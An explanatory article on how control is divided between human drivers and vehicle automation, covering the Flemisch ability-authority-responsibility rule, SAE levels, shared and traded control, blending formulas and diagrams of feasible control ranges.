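# Feasible divisions of control between human and machine when time and conditions limit what each can do

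## What does it mean to divide control between a human and a machine?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, examine how a person and a computer divide the work of running a vehicle, an aircraft or anything else that both can operate. A control distribution is one way of dividing that work. Researchers often write it as two percentages. A car with no assistance is 100% human and 0% machine, a driverless taxi is 0% human and 100% machine, and a system where both contribute is somewhere in between. A shorter notation gives only the human share, h, which runs from 0 (machine only) to 1 (human only).

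Suppose a car has a competent driver and a system that can steer, accelerate and brake. On a dry motorway in light traffic, either could do all the driving, or they could share it in many different proportions. Then a loose tyre rolls out from behind a lorry thirty metres ahead. At 120 km/h the car covers that distance in 0.9 seconds, which leaves the driver almost no time to notice the tyre, decide what to do and get a foot onto the brake. The system may not stop the car in time either, but it can start braking sooner.

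In thick fog, the driver of the same car cannot see far enough to hold a normal speed, and the cameras may not detect the lane markings, though a radar may still detect the vehicle in front. Perhaps neither the driver nor the machine could manage alone, but they could manage together, with the machine keeping the distance and the driver judging the road. Or perhaps they could not manage even together, and the car should stop. The driver and the equipment are the same in all three situations, but the workable ways of dividing the driving differ.

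### Control as a loop

Much of the vocabulary for describing how humans and machines divide control comes from *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012). In that paper, to have control is to influence a situation so that it develops, or stays, the way the controlling party prefers. This usually takes a loop of perceiving, choosing an action and acting. For example, a driver sees the car drifting towards the lane line, decides to steer back and turns the wheel, then starts the loop again by looking to see whether that worked.

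The loop breaks easily when a driver looks away from the road. The driver can keep steering but can't see the result, which engineers call open-loop control. Flemisch, Adams and colleagues noted in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003) that drivers have to keep side tasks such as checking the fuel gauge short, and that most people have discovered this limit by trying to read a map in heavy traffic. The parts of the loop can also be divided between human and machine. A lane departure warning system, for example, handles perception and leaves the decision and the steering to the driver.

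*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, strongly discourages talk of who "has control". The word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings, and saying that a driver does not have control may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority. Its preferred question is who performs the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, managing speed, watching for and responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The objection is fair, and the standard's own remedy is to state carefully which kind of control is meant. For driving, control here means the loop of perception, choice and action by which a person or machine performs this task.

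### Ability, authority and responsibility

Flemisch and colleagues define ability as the means or skill to perceive, select an adequate action and act. The means include resources such as time. An experienced driver who has only half a second to respond to the tyre therefore lacks the ability to brake for it, even though their skill is unchanged.

Authority is permission, and it comes in two kinds. Control authority is permission to exercise a given share of control, and the designer usually grants it in advance. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, is permitted to accelerate and brake but not to steer. Change authority is permission to change how control is distributed. In the prototype cars of HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated driving, the driver could switch between modes at will, but in ordinary driving the machine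 could only propose a switch.

Responsibility includes both the duty that someone takes on beforehand and the blame or liability that others assess afterwards. Commonly, developers are responsible for ensuring that the machine behaves correctly by the standards of the time, and the driver is responsible for using it as the manual describes. A driver who switches on a motorway system in a narrow lane, against the manual, is then responsible for that choice. If the system steers into a barrier on the motorway, its developers are expected to account for it.

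The 2012 article ties these concepts together with a rule of design:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Neither the human nor the machine should be responsible for more than it is authorized to do, or authorized to do more than it is able to do. In an extreme violation, the machine would do all the driving while the human kept all the responsibility. This rule is a recommendation that the engineering does not enforce. A designer can grant authority by changing a line of code, but can't make a driver react faster that way.

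### From the loose rein to the automation scale

The idea of a scale from manual to fully automated driving draws a good deal on horse riding. By the end of the twentieth century, airliners had acquired automation one device at a time, and pilots were asking what it was doing. In their 2003 memorandum, Flemisch and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proposed the horse and rider as a better model. A cyclist hurrying through a crowded park cannot steer and read a map at once, but a mounted policeman can because the horse avoids trees and people without instruction. The rider can tighten the reins to command the horse directly or loosen them to let it pick its path, and if danger appears suddenly, the horse tries to react in time. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged that horses need watching and that riding takes substantial training.

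Earlier researchers had already moved beyond a simple choice between manual and automatic control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten levels, and in 2000 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension, so that a machine might do much of the information gathering and little of the deciding. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility*, instead placed the degrees of automation on one continuous line, with regions for assisted, semi-automated, highly automated and fully automated control. Adaptive cruise control counts as semi-automated because it handles speed completely and leaves the steering to the driver. They called this a strongly simplified perspective and defended it as easy to communicate.

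HAVEit applied the scale to vehicles. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, one of the project's aims was to divide tasks better between the driver and a "co-driving system". The system was meant to hand the driving back step by step when trouble approached, whereas older assistance systems switched off. The prototypes had assisted, semi-automated and highly automated modes. In the highly automated mode, the machine did most of the driving, but the driver still took part.

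### How the scale relates to the SAE levels

Most public discussion uses the SAE levels instead. They assign roles, as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system reaches its limits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
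| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Human, on request | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The "conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances its makers designed it for. Waymo's driverless taxis are the usual current example of Level 4, and Božović (2026) treats them as such in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*. Within their domain, these taxis routinely operate at the machine-only end of the scale. Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, reports that an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities. The institute also found that the federal system for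 monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

The six levels run in roughly the same direction as the automation scale, but they are categories rather than points along it. SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. A manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no test measures it. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if it meets one road it cannot handle. The level therefore gives little information about what the human and machine can each do at a particular moment.

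The loose tyre shows most clearly how the SAE levels differ from the automation scale. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the SAE levels because it intervenes only for a moment and does none of the driving on a sustained basis. A Level 0 car that brakes by itself for the tyre therefore stays at Level 0. On the automation scale, the braking moves to the machine's end for a second or two. Those seconds matter most when the question is who can act in time, so the continuous scale, though crude, is more useful here. The levels may change, as the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists a successor to the 2021 edition.

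### Sharing and trading

A position in the middle of the scale does not specify how the human and machine combine their efforts. In shared control, they act on the same task at the same time. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of an early lane-keeping system that supplied about 80% of the force needed to keep the car on the road. The driver had to supply the rest and so stayed in the control loop.

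In traded control, the human and the machine take turns. Two pilots do this when one announces "I take control" and the other replies "You have it". Much conventional automation works in a similar way. The driver switches it on and is then often no longer involved in that task.

Trading control and sharing it cause different problems. A human and a machine that trade control need a clear handover, or each may act as if the other is driving. If they share control, they can work against each other, as when a road forks and the driver wants to go left while the machine steers right. Which arrangement works better is disputed.

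Some mixtures fit neither description. With adaptive cruise control, the machine manages speed while the driver steers, so they work at the same time but on different tasks. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver chooses whole manoeuvres through a special interface and the machine carries them out.

### Possible, permitted and best

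The human and the machine each need the ability to exercise control, and that ability depends on the situation. Some distributions of control are therefore impossible at some moments, even if the designer permits them and the driver wants them. The distributions that both human and machine can handle in a given situation make up the feasible range, which Flemisch and colleagues draw as bars along the automation scale.

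On the clear motorway, the range may cover the whole scale. The tyre limits it to the machine's end. Fog might remove both ends and leave a stretch in the middle, and worse weather can leave no feasible distribution at all. SAE International mentions white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions in which even a Level 5 system might have to pull over and wait. The range also depends on what the car is attempting. Fog that a driver can't handle at 120 km/h may be manageable at 40 km/h, so slowing down can make some distributions feasible again.

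People often confuse whether a division of control is possible with whether it is permitted. If the human in a Level 3 car, whose role is to take over on request, falls asleep, they still hold that role under the SAE definitions, so the design still depends on a handover that cannot happen while they sleep. A division can also be possible but not permitted. A Level 5 car might be able to drive in Canada but stay in the United States because Canadian law forbids it to operate there.

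A possible distribution of control is not necessarily a good one, and HAVEit's engineers built this distinction into their software. *Towards Highly Automated Driving* (Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues, 2010) describes a unit that used data on the driver's state, the vehicle and the surroundings to determine which modes were available and which one was optimal. If the current mode was not the optimal one, the unit started a transition.

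Which division of control is "optimal" can depend on the standard used to judge it. In a simulator study reported in the second of the 2008 papers, ten people drove a winding road under four degrees of automation while doing a visual search task. They completed an average of 6.6 search tasks when driving manually and 35.2 under full automation, which also kept the car in its lane more precisely. Full automation was clearly best on those measures. The experimenters then made the automation fail in a curve, with a warning sound. All five people who had been in the fully automated mode left the road. The other five had been in the highly automated mode, adding a little force in the curves, and they all stayed on the road, although some strayed briefly into the opposite lane.

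Ten people is a very small sample, and Flemisch and colleagues urged caution with these preliminary data. The pattern is still plausible, and it makes the best distribution of control harder to choose. A driver's ability depends partly on what the driver was just doing, so the current distribution helps determine which distributions will be possible next.

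## What does a percentage of control measure?

A split such as "80% machine, 20% human" has no definite meaning until someone chooses what to count. In driving, it could mean that the machine supplies 80% of the steering force, does four out of five subtasks, drives 80% of the time or makes 80% of the decisions. These percentages can be very different for the same trip.

### One trip, four measures

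In a hypothetical 20-minute drive through a town, the car has automatic emergency braking and no other assistance. The driver does all the steering and stops nine times for lights and junctions, each time from 54 km/h (15 metres per second). Then a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver fails to react, and the car brakes itself from the same speed to a standstill in two seconds.

The machine was in control for 2 of the 1,200 seconds, or about 0.2% of the time, and did none of the steering. It made one of the ten stops, and all ten took the same amount of speed off the car, so its share of the braking input is 10%. If an ordinary stop takes 6 seconds, the machine's share of the time spent braking is 2 seconds out of 56, or about 3.6%.

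To count subtasks, someone first has to list them. SAE International's description of the driving task gives six. At some point in the trip the machine did three of these (watching, responding and managing speed), or 50%. If watching and responding count as one subtask, the figure drops to two out of five, or 40%. Decisions are even harder to count. If the driver made 49, such as when to turn or change lanes, and the machine made one, the machine's share is 2%, but this gives a lane change the same weight as the stop that saved the pedestrian.

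| Measure | Machine's share of the whole trip | Machine's share during the emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.2% | 100% |
| Braking input | 10% | 100% |
| Subtasks | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions | 2% | 100% |

The period matters as much as the quantity, because an average over the whole trip buries the emergency.

Anyone giving a percentage also has to say which control it refers to. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) explains that a driver may share the steering with a motor while working the pedals alone, or share the steering and trade the speed with adaptive cruise control. It classes emergency braking as traded control, since it can activate by itself and override the driver. Combining steering and speed into one figure would require converting between degrees of steering and metres per second of braking, and there is no natural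 way to do that.

Even for a single control, the share of force can be misleading. Power steering may supply much of the effort of turning the wheels, but the driver alone chooses where the car goes. According to *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020), the original 1978 definition of shared control was broad enough to include power steering. A later, stricter definition by Abbink and colleagues requires that the human and the machine each be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances, which rules out anti-lock brakes, for example.

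### Blending two commands

Engineers who build shared control need a number that a computer can use, and here the percentage has an exact meaning. A common method takes a weighted average of the two commands:

u = h × (human input) + (1 − h) × (machine input)

The result, u, is the command that reaches the vehicle. Suppose the car has steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The driver's command is 10 degrees of steering and the machine's is 4. The car steers 8.5 degrees if h is 0.75 and 5.2 degrees if h is 0.2.

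Readers have to check whether a weight measures the human's share of control or the machine's. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, use it for the human's share, whereas Marcano and colleagues use it for the machine's. A weight of 0.8 therefore means mostly human control in the first review and mostly machine control in the second.

An observer who knows both commands can work backwards to the human share:

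h = (u − machine input) / (human input − machine input)

In the example, that is (8.5 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 0.75. But if the driver and the machine both ask for 4 degrees, the car steers 4 degrees whatever the value of h. The equation becomes zero divided by zero, and h can't be worked out from the car's path. So h describes whose command prevails when they disagree, which makes it closer to control authority than to control exercised. The independence of other machines is also hard to measure from the outside. According to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), researchers could apply the existing measures only during design or testing, and none relied on observed behaviour. The paper outlines a possible measure that does.

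The weight can stay fixed or change from moment to moment. One scheme that Wang and colleagues review classifies situations as safe, dangerous or in between. The vehicle follows only the driver in safe situations and only the controller in dangerous ones, and a preset rule mixes their commands in between. Other designers adjust the assistance to the driver's workload. Some use game theory instead of a preset weight. They model the driver and the controller as two players, each choosing the best input given what the other does, and calculate the balance from those choices. None of these methods guarantees that an average is safe, because averaging a plan to pass an obstacle on the left with a plan to pass it on the right can steer the vehicle into the obstacle.

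### Sharing through the steering wheel

Marcano and colleagues note that the formula does not fit the torques, or turning forces, in a conventional car. The driver's hands and the assistance motor turn the same shaft, so their torques add, and software can reduce only the motor's torque.

Force-feedback steering, which researchers call haptic shared control, uses this connection. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compares it to two people moving a piece of furniture. The motor turns the wheel towards the machine's target angle, and the driver feels the wheel move. The driver can override the motor by gripping harder and tensing the arm muscles, or yield by relaxing while keeping both hands on the wheel.

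The effect resembles blending. In a simplified picture, the arms and the motor are two springs attached to the wheel, each pulling towards its own angle. The wheel settles where the pulls cancel:

wheel angle = (arm stiffness × human angle + motor stiffness × machine angle) / (arm stiffness + motor stiffness)

This is the blending formula again, with h equal to the arm stiffness divided by the total stiffness. If the arms are three times as stiff as the motor, h is 0.75 and the wheel in the earlier example settles at 8.5 degrees. If the driver relaxes to a quarter of the motor's stiffness, h falls to 0.2 and the wheel moves to 5.2 degrees. Real steering is more complicated, because the tyres push the wheel back towards the centre and the motor may push harder the longer an error lasts. Still, the driver can change the balance instantly without anyone setting a value for h.

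The mechanical link also affects whether the driver or the machine controls the steering when their inputs conflict. In a conventional car, a driver who pushes hard enough can overpower the motor. With steer-by-wire, the designer can let the machine override the driver, however hard the driver pushes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared force-feedback steering with two ways of trading control. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second past ten obstacles per run. Two of the ten did not appear on the driver's screen, and the automation received no data about another two. In one trading scheme, the driver switched the automation on and off with a button. In the other, the automation took over when it predicted a collision, and its motor was set stiff enough to overpower the driver. The table gives the percentage of obstacles that the vehicle hit.

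| Scheme | Hidden from driver | Hidden from automation | Visible to both | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force-feedback steering | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Driver switches by button | 6.1% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Automation takes over | 28.8% | 0% | 1.5% | 6.7% |

All three schemes reduced collisions, since the driver or the automation alone would hit the 20% of obstacles hidden from it. But the schemes also led to a few collisions with obstacles visible to both, which neither the driver nor the automation hit when working alone. Force-feedback steering had the fewest collisions, though the overall differences between schemes were not statistically significant. When the driver could not see the obstacle, automatic takeover clearly did worse than the other two schemes. The study can't establish which scheme is best, because it tested only eleven people in a basic simulator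 and all of them had been warned about hidden obstacles. But the participants and the automation shared the steering effectively without a prescribed percentage of control.

### A cap on the driver's share

Other researchers do prescribe percentages. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) caps the driver's share of the steering while an automated car hands control back. A camera system rates the driver's attention as high or low from posture, gaze and blinking. The car also estimates the stiffness of the driver's arms and rates their muscle state as high if the stiffness exceeds 2.5 newton-metres per radian.

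If both ratings are low, the cap is 30%. One high rating raises it to 60%, and two raise it to 90%. The cap becomes 100% once the driver has two high ratings and an actual share of at least 90%. When that share has stayed between 90% and 100% for 1.5 seconds, the machine withdraws.

The actual share, limited by the cap, is the driver's torque divided by the torque the machine calculates the car needs to follow the centre of the lane. A driver who supplies 0.6 newton-metres when the curve needs 1 has a share of 60%, if the cap allows it. On a straight road the required torque is close to zero, so the division no longer gives a meaningful share, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge. The measure also uses the machine's path as the standard, so a driver who takes a different safe line through the curve scores as if they were steering badly.

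During the handover, the machine adds whatever torque the driver doesn't supply, so the total always equals the calculated requirement. By these equations, the car would follow the same path whether the driver supplied 10% or 60% of the torque. The driver's effort helps determine when the handover ends, but not where the car goes until then. If control means influencing what happens, a driver who supplies 60% of the torque during the handover has hardly any control.

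In the test, 26 people read the news on a phone while a real car drove itself at 10 metres per second on a closed test area. They then took over the steering in a gentle curve or during a lane change. With the new interface, they reached stable steering an average of 4.4 seconds after the request, compared with about 8 seconds when the machine's torque faded out. Their steering was also more consistent. However, the trials included no emergencies, and they compared two complete interfaces, one of which also guided the driver through the wheel, so they can't show whether caps of 30%, 60% and 90% work better than, say, 20%, 50% and 80%. The steps are based on two high-or-low ratings and on thresholds that the designers chose in advance, and the data give no reason to think that a driver with a 60% cap is twice as able as one with a 30% cap.

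### When the shares do not add up to 100%

The two weights in the blending formula add up to 100% only because engineers defined them that way. On the road, the human and the machine together can still do too little or too much.

Suppose a bend needs 4 newton-metres of steering torque. The driver believes the lane-keeping system is steering and rests their hands lightly on the wheel, supplying only 0.4 newton-metres. The system supplies nothing because its software has registered the driver as steering and put it on standby. The driver therefore has 100% of the control as a share of the torque supplied, but 10% as a share of the torque the bend needs. The machine has 0% on either measure, so the bend has a control deficit of 90% and the car runs wide.

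A control surplus is the opposite. The driver and the system each supply the full 4 newton-metres, as if each were in charge. The total is 200% of the requirement, so the car cuts across the inside of the bend. If they steer in different directions, they push against each other instead.

Flemisch and colleagues trace such states to a mismatch between the driver's belief and the machine's record of who is driving. For example, a driver may press a button to hand over control and assume the machine has taken it, when the machine is unable to. De Winter and colleagues point out that people are more likely to mistake which mode a system is in when it has many modes and changes between them automatically. Their example is the modern car, in which lane keeping, emergency braking and traffic light detection may each be on or off. Even without such a mistake, a deficit can occur if neither the driver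 nor the machine can do what the situation requires.

Flemisch and colleagues consider a deficit of control more dangerous than a surplus, because a car without enough control may crash. They expect a surplus mainly to annoy the driver, who can resolve it by taking a larger share. They may underestimate the risk of a surplus, since Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that conflicts at the wheel can cause accidents in the worst cases. HAVEit's designers guarded against deficits by letting control overlap briefly. The machine kept its share until it detected signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel, force on the steering or pedals, or a button press.

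### What a single scale leaves out

Two cars could each be "80% machine" if one automates most of the steering and the other automates most of the braking, but only the second would brake automatically for a pedestrian. The main complaint against single scales and lists of levels is that they hide such differences, and practical experience supports this complaint.

Several airlines once trained pilots to think in fixed levels of automation. They gave up the rigid definitions after finding that these "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist", according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning quote in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other devices independently, in combinations that have no obvious order. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue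 in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that autonomy has at least two dimensions: a machine's ability to manage without help, and its freedom to act without outside control. A machine can be low on one and high on the other. They cite a US Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon to abandon its debate over definitions of levels, partly because each of a mission's many functions can have its own division between human and computer.

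Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels predict how people will perform. They looked at a meta-analysis of 18 experiments and found that only four had used anyone other than students. Those four, together with their own simulator study of nuclear plant operators, gave little support to the predictions for complex work. They accept that levels may predict performance in simpler settings.

The defence of levels is that designers need a way to compare options before a system exists. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Because the model treats each function separately, it avoids part of the complaint about single scales. David Kaber, to whom Jamieson and Skraaning were replying, accepted that the predictions were imprecise but argued for keeping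 levels until something better came along. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that a mixture of simplification and elaboration can address some of the doubts about the usefulness of levels in design. These arguments make a reasonable case for using levels to lay out choices, but they do not answer the evidence that levels predict poorly in complex work.

Drivers may need a much cruder description than a percentage. Consumers are often confused about what their cars can do, and *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* proposes just two consumer labels, "driving" and "riding". These are more useful than "80%" to a driver who has to know whether to watch the road.

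### Which uses are justified

A percentage of control has its clearest meaning as a setting in a controller that blends human and machine commands, where changing it has a defined effect. A percentage can also be a sound measurement if it is given with the control, the period and the standard of comparison. For example, "The driver supplied 60% of the steering torque that the machine calculated for this bend" includes all three, but it doesn't show how much the driver influenced the car's path.

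Designers can use the scale more loosely to sketch the feasible range. For one function in one situation, they can often order the possible modes from most human control to most machine control, and ask which ones both the human and the machine could handle. Only the order has to be right, so 60% doesn't need to mean twice as much control as 30%.

These percentages can't be used to compare cars that automate different functions, and those for steering and braking can't be added together. They also can't be used to apportion blame, because a share of torque or time doesn't measure what each party should have done. Courts judge that when they divide liability into percentages after a crash.

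## How can the workable range be drawn and written down?

In a diagram published in 2012, Flemisch and colleagues draw two horizontal bars above the automation scale, which runs from manual driving at the left end to fully automated driving at the right. The upper bar covers every control distribution the human can handle in one particular situation, and the lower bar covers every distribution the machine can handle. A distribution is feasible only if it falls where the bars overlap, because each side has to be capable of its own part.

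The human or the machine can handle a distribution if it can do its own share. At h = 0.4, the driver's share is 40% of the driving and the machine's is the other 60%. A driver who can handle h = 0.4 may still be unable to drive alone.

### Two bars and their overlap

The bars translate easily into set notation, although the 2012 article does not use any. For a situation s, let H(s) be the values of h that the human can handle and M(s) the values that the machine can handle. The feasible range F(s) contains the values that belong to both:

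F(s) = H(s) ∩ M(s)

On the clear motorway, both sets and the feasible range run from 0 to 1. In the article's first example, the human can do all the work, but the machine needs the human to do at least 20% of it. H(s) still runs from 0 to 1, but M(s) and the feasible range run from 0.2 to 1. A weak machine removes low values of h from the range, and a weak human removes high ones.

The second example is a difficult driving environment, which the human can't handle without substantial help. The feasible range is now 0.2 to 0.4, so the machine has to do between 60% and 80% of the work. If the lower limit is again the machine's need for 20% human control, the bars look like this:

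```
Human share (h)     1       0.8     0.6     0.4     0.2     0
Human can handle                            =================
Machine can handle  =================================
Both can handle                             =========
```

For an emergency in which the driver can't react quickly enough, Flemisch and colleagues draw the manoeuvre at 5% human and 95% machine control. If 5% is the most the driver can contribute, H(s) runs only from 0 to 0.05. If the machine can do the rest, whatever the driver contributes, the feasible range is also 0 to 0.05.

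All these percentages are illustrations. The 40% of the work that a driver could do in a difficult environment, for example, was not measured, and the article gives no method for measuring it.

### When the bars do not meet

Suppose the emergency happens to a car whose machine needs at least 20% human control. The driver can handle values of h up to 0.05, and the machine can handle values of 0.2 or more. No value is in both sets, so the feasible range is empty.

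Adding the maximum shares of driver and machine also gives the size of the gap or overlap between them. A machine that needs 20% human control can do at most 80% of the work. Adding the driver's 5% makes 85%, which leaves a control deficit of 15%. In the difficult environment, the driver can do up to 40% and the machine up to 80%. The total is 120%, so the feasible range is 20 percentage points wide. This shortcut works only when each bar is unbroken and reaches its own end of the scale.

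If the range is empty, shifting control between the driver and the machine can't solve the problem. The situation, or what one of them can do, has to change first, as when a car slows down in fog. With the loose tyre there is no time for that, and perhaps the most the car can do is hit the tyre at a lower speed.

### Adding permission

Designers usually build only a few of the possible distributions. Flemisch and colleagues therefore add short bars for control authority, one for each permitted mode. In their example, the human has 80% of the control in one mode and 20% in the other. A solid border marks the active mode, and a dashed border marks one that is available but inactive. The bars have some width because the split within a mode varies a little.

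Arrows show change authority. A solid arrow means the human or machine may move control in that direction, and a dashed arrow means they may only propose the move. In the emergency drawing, the machine may move control towards full automation, while the human may only move it back towards manual driving.

If A(s) is the set of permitted values, the car can use only the distributions in H(s) ∩ M(s) ∩ A(s). Suppose a car has three modes, with human shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

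| Situation | Human can handle | Machine can handle | Feasible range | Modes that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Machine needs 20% human control | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Difficult environment | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | None |
| Emergency, fully capable machine | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.05 | None |
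| Emergency, machine needs 20% human control | 0 to 0.05 | 0.2 to 1 | Empty | None |

In the difficult environment, the driver and the machine could manage together, but the car has no mode that lets them. A fourth mode at 0.3 would solve this. The emergency with a fully capable machine has the same problem, which HAVEit's designers dealt with by adding an emergency setting close to full automation that the machine could switch on itself. No new mode would help in the last row.

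The whole width of a mode should also fit inside the feasible range, with some room to spare. If a mode nominally set at 0.2 actually varies between 0.15 and 0.25, part of it lies outside a feasible range of 0.2 to 0.4.

Software can make such checks, as it did in HAVEit. *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, describes a prototype based on the horse-and-rider idea. It has three modes, Tight Rein, Loose Rein and Secured Rein, and the driver can switch between them by gripping the controls more or less firmly. Secured Rein lets the driver take both hands off, but only under certain conditions, such as on a specially certified road. If the driver presses the button for Tight Rein with both hands still off the controls, the software gives a warning and stops the change, since it could leave nobody steering.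 This safeguard is sensible, but hands on the controls are weak evidence that the driver is able to take over, because a driver can hold a steering wheel without looking at the road.

Other engineers let the permitted share vary continuously. In *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025), the machine's share depends on two scores, one for the driver's insight into avoiding a collision and one for the driver's ability to avoid it:

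machine's share = the larger of a fixed minimum and (1 − insight) × (1 − ability)

With both scores at 0.5 and a minimum of, say, 0.1, the machine's share is 0.25. The minimum means that fully manual driving is never permitted, however good the driver is. Because the scores are multiplied, a driver with an insight score close to 1 and an ability score close to 0 gets almost all the control. That driver should have very little, since they understand the danger but can't act on it in time.

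### Actual control and responsibility

Two vertical lines show how much control the human and the machine are actually exercising, and they meet when the two amounts add up to 100%. A marker labelled C shows the intended distribution of control, for example the one shown on the car's display. The actual distribution may differ from this after a failed handover. A marker labelled R shows roughly how responsibility is divided, since Flemisch and colleagues point out that responsibility is rarely a precise number before an accident.

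With everything in one drawing, a designer can check whether the human and the machine each meet the consistency rule, responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability. In the difficult environment, the driver can do at most 40% of the work. A mode that assigns the driver 80% breaks the rule, because authority exceeds ability. A mode that assigns the driver 30% but leaves them responsible for everything the car does also breaks it, because responsibility exceeds authority.

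A car in which nobody has any authority or responsibility still satisfies the inequality. The fuller version in the 2012 article rules this out by requiring that a partner with enough ability and authority controls the car. It also requires that whoever has more control carries more of the responsibility or, if that is a machine, that the people behind it do.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) apply the rule to AI systems in general, including software that screens job applicants. They treat responsibility as something only humans can have, so responsibility for the machine's part has to trace back to particular people, such as its engineers, its users or the managers who chose it.

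Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also argue that giving a human the final say does not satisfy the rule. A driver may have final authority over a fully autonomous car but be unable to use it because they have lost track of the traffic, lost the skill through lack of practice, or been warned of danger only at the last second. Similarly, a manager may have the final say on hiring but sign off on a program's recommendations without assessing the candidates.

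At one point their paper also states the converse, that authority should not be smaller than ability. Combined with the original rule, this would require authority and ability to be equal, which seems too strict. A designer can have good reasons to withhold authority from a capable party, and every car with only a few modes does so to some extent. The converse is more convincing when only one side can act. If the machine could brake for the tyre but the designer has not permitted it to, the car will hit the tyre even though it satisfies the original rule.

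The HAVEit project deliberately broke the rule in one case, because the law at the time required that the driver always be able to override the machine, even in an emergency the driver was too slow to handle.

### What the drawing leaves out

The diagram shows only one moment. A driver who is reading while the car drives itself might be able to handle h = 0.8 ten seconds from now but not immediately, so a bar for "the human" that ignores this delay is too long. Strictly, H depends on the current distribution of control and the time available as well as on the situation. Flemisch and colleagues partly make up for this by drawing several diagrams in sequence. In their takeover example, the car prompts the driver to take more control before the machine's bar shrinks. That requires predicting how the bars will change, which a single diagram doesn't show.

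The bars also end at exact points, although nobody knows the limits that precisely. Ability is a matter of probability, so a bar means, for example, "succeeds at least 99% of the time", and a stricter standard gives a shorter bar. A distribution can lie inside both bars and still miss that standard. If the driver and the machine each do their part correctly 99% of the time, both parts are needed and the failures are independent, the combination succeeds only about 98% of the time.

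Because the diagram uses a single scale, it hides the separate subtasks, which may be its most serious omission. Suppose that steering and speed each count for half of the driving, and that low sun has blinded the car's cameras while its radar still works. The machine can keep its distance from the car ahead but can't detect the lane. The arrangement works if the driver steers and the machine manages the speed, but the car leaves the road if they swap tasks. Since h is 0.5 in both cases, a single bar can't show that one is feasible and the other isn't. Separate diagrams for steering and speed would solve this, but they would lose the simplicity that makes the diagram useful.

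For similar reasons, a bar drawn for one car may be wrong for another at the same level of automation. Flemisch, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Systems Integration to Human Systems Migration*, call a move between such cars "sideways migration". In their example, a driver changes from a radar-based adaptive cruise control to a camera-based one, which may have unforeseen effects in heavy rain. The machine's bar for heavy rain may therefore differ between the two cars.

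A continuous bar also can't represent a range with a gap, where both ends of the scale work but the middle fails. The set notation can represent such a range because H(s) and M(s) may consist of separate pieces, and a designer could draw it as two bars.

### Calculating the range

A designer could test each level of automation by computer instead of estimating the bars by eye. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, define a level by the list of actions the machine may take rather than by a percentage. They treat driving as a game in which the machine chooses among its permitted actions, and the behavior of the human and other traffic, along with any sensor errors, counts as the other moves. A winning strategy for the machine keeps the car safe whatever those other moves are.

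If a winning strategy exists from the starting position, the level is feasible for that driver model in that situation. Otherwise, the designers give the machine more actions or refine the driver model, then search again. The level fails if any possible sequence of moves leads to a crash, however unlikely that sequence is.

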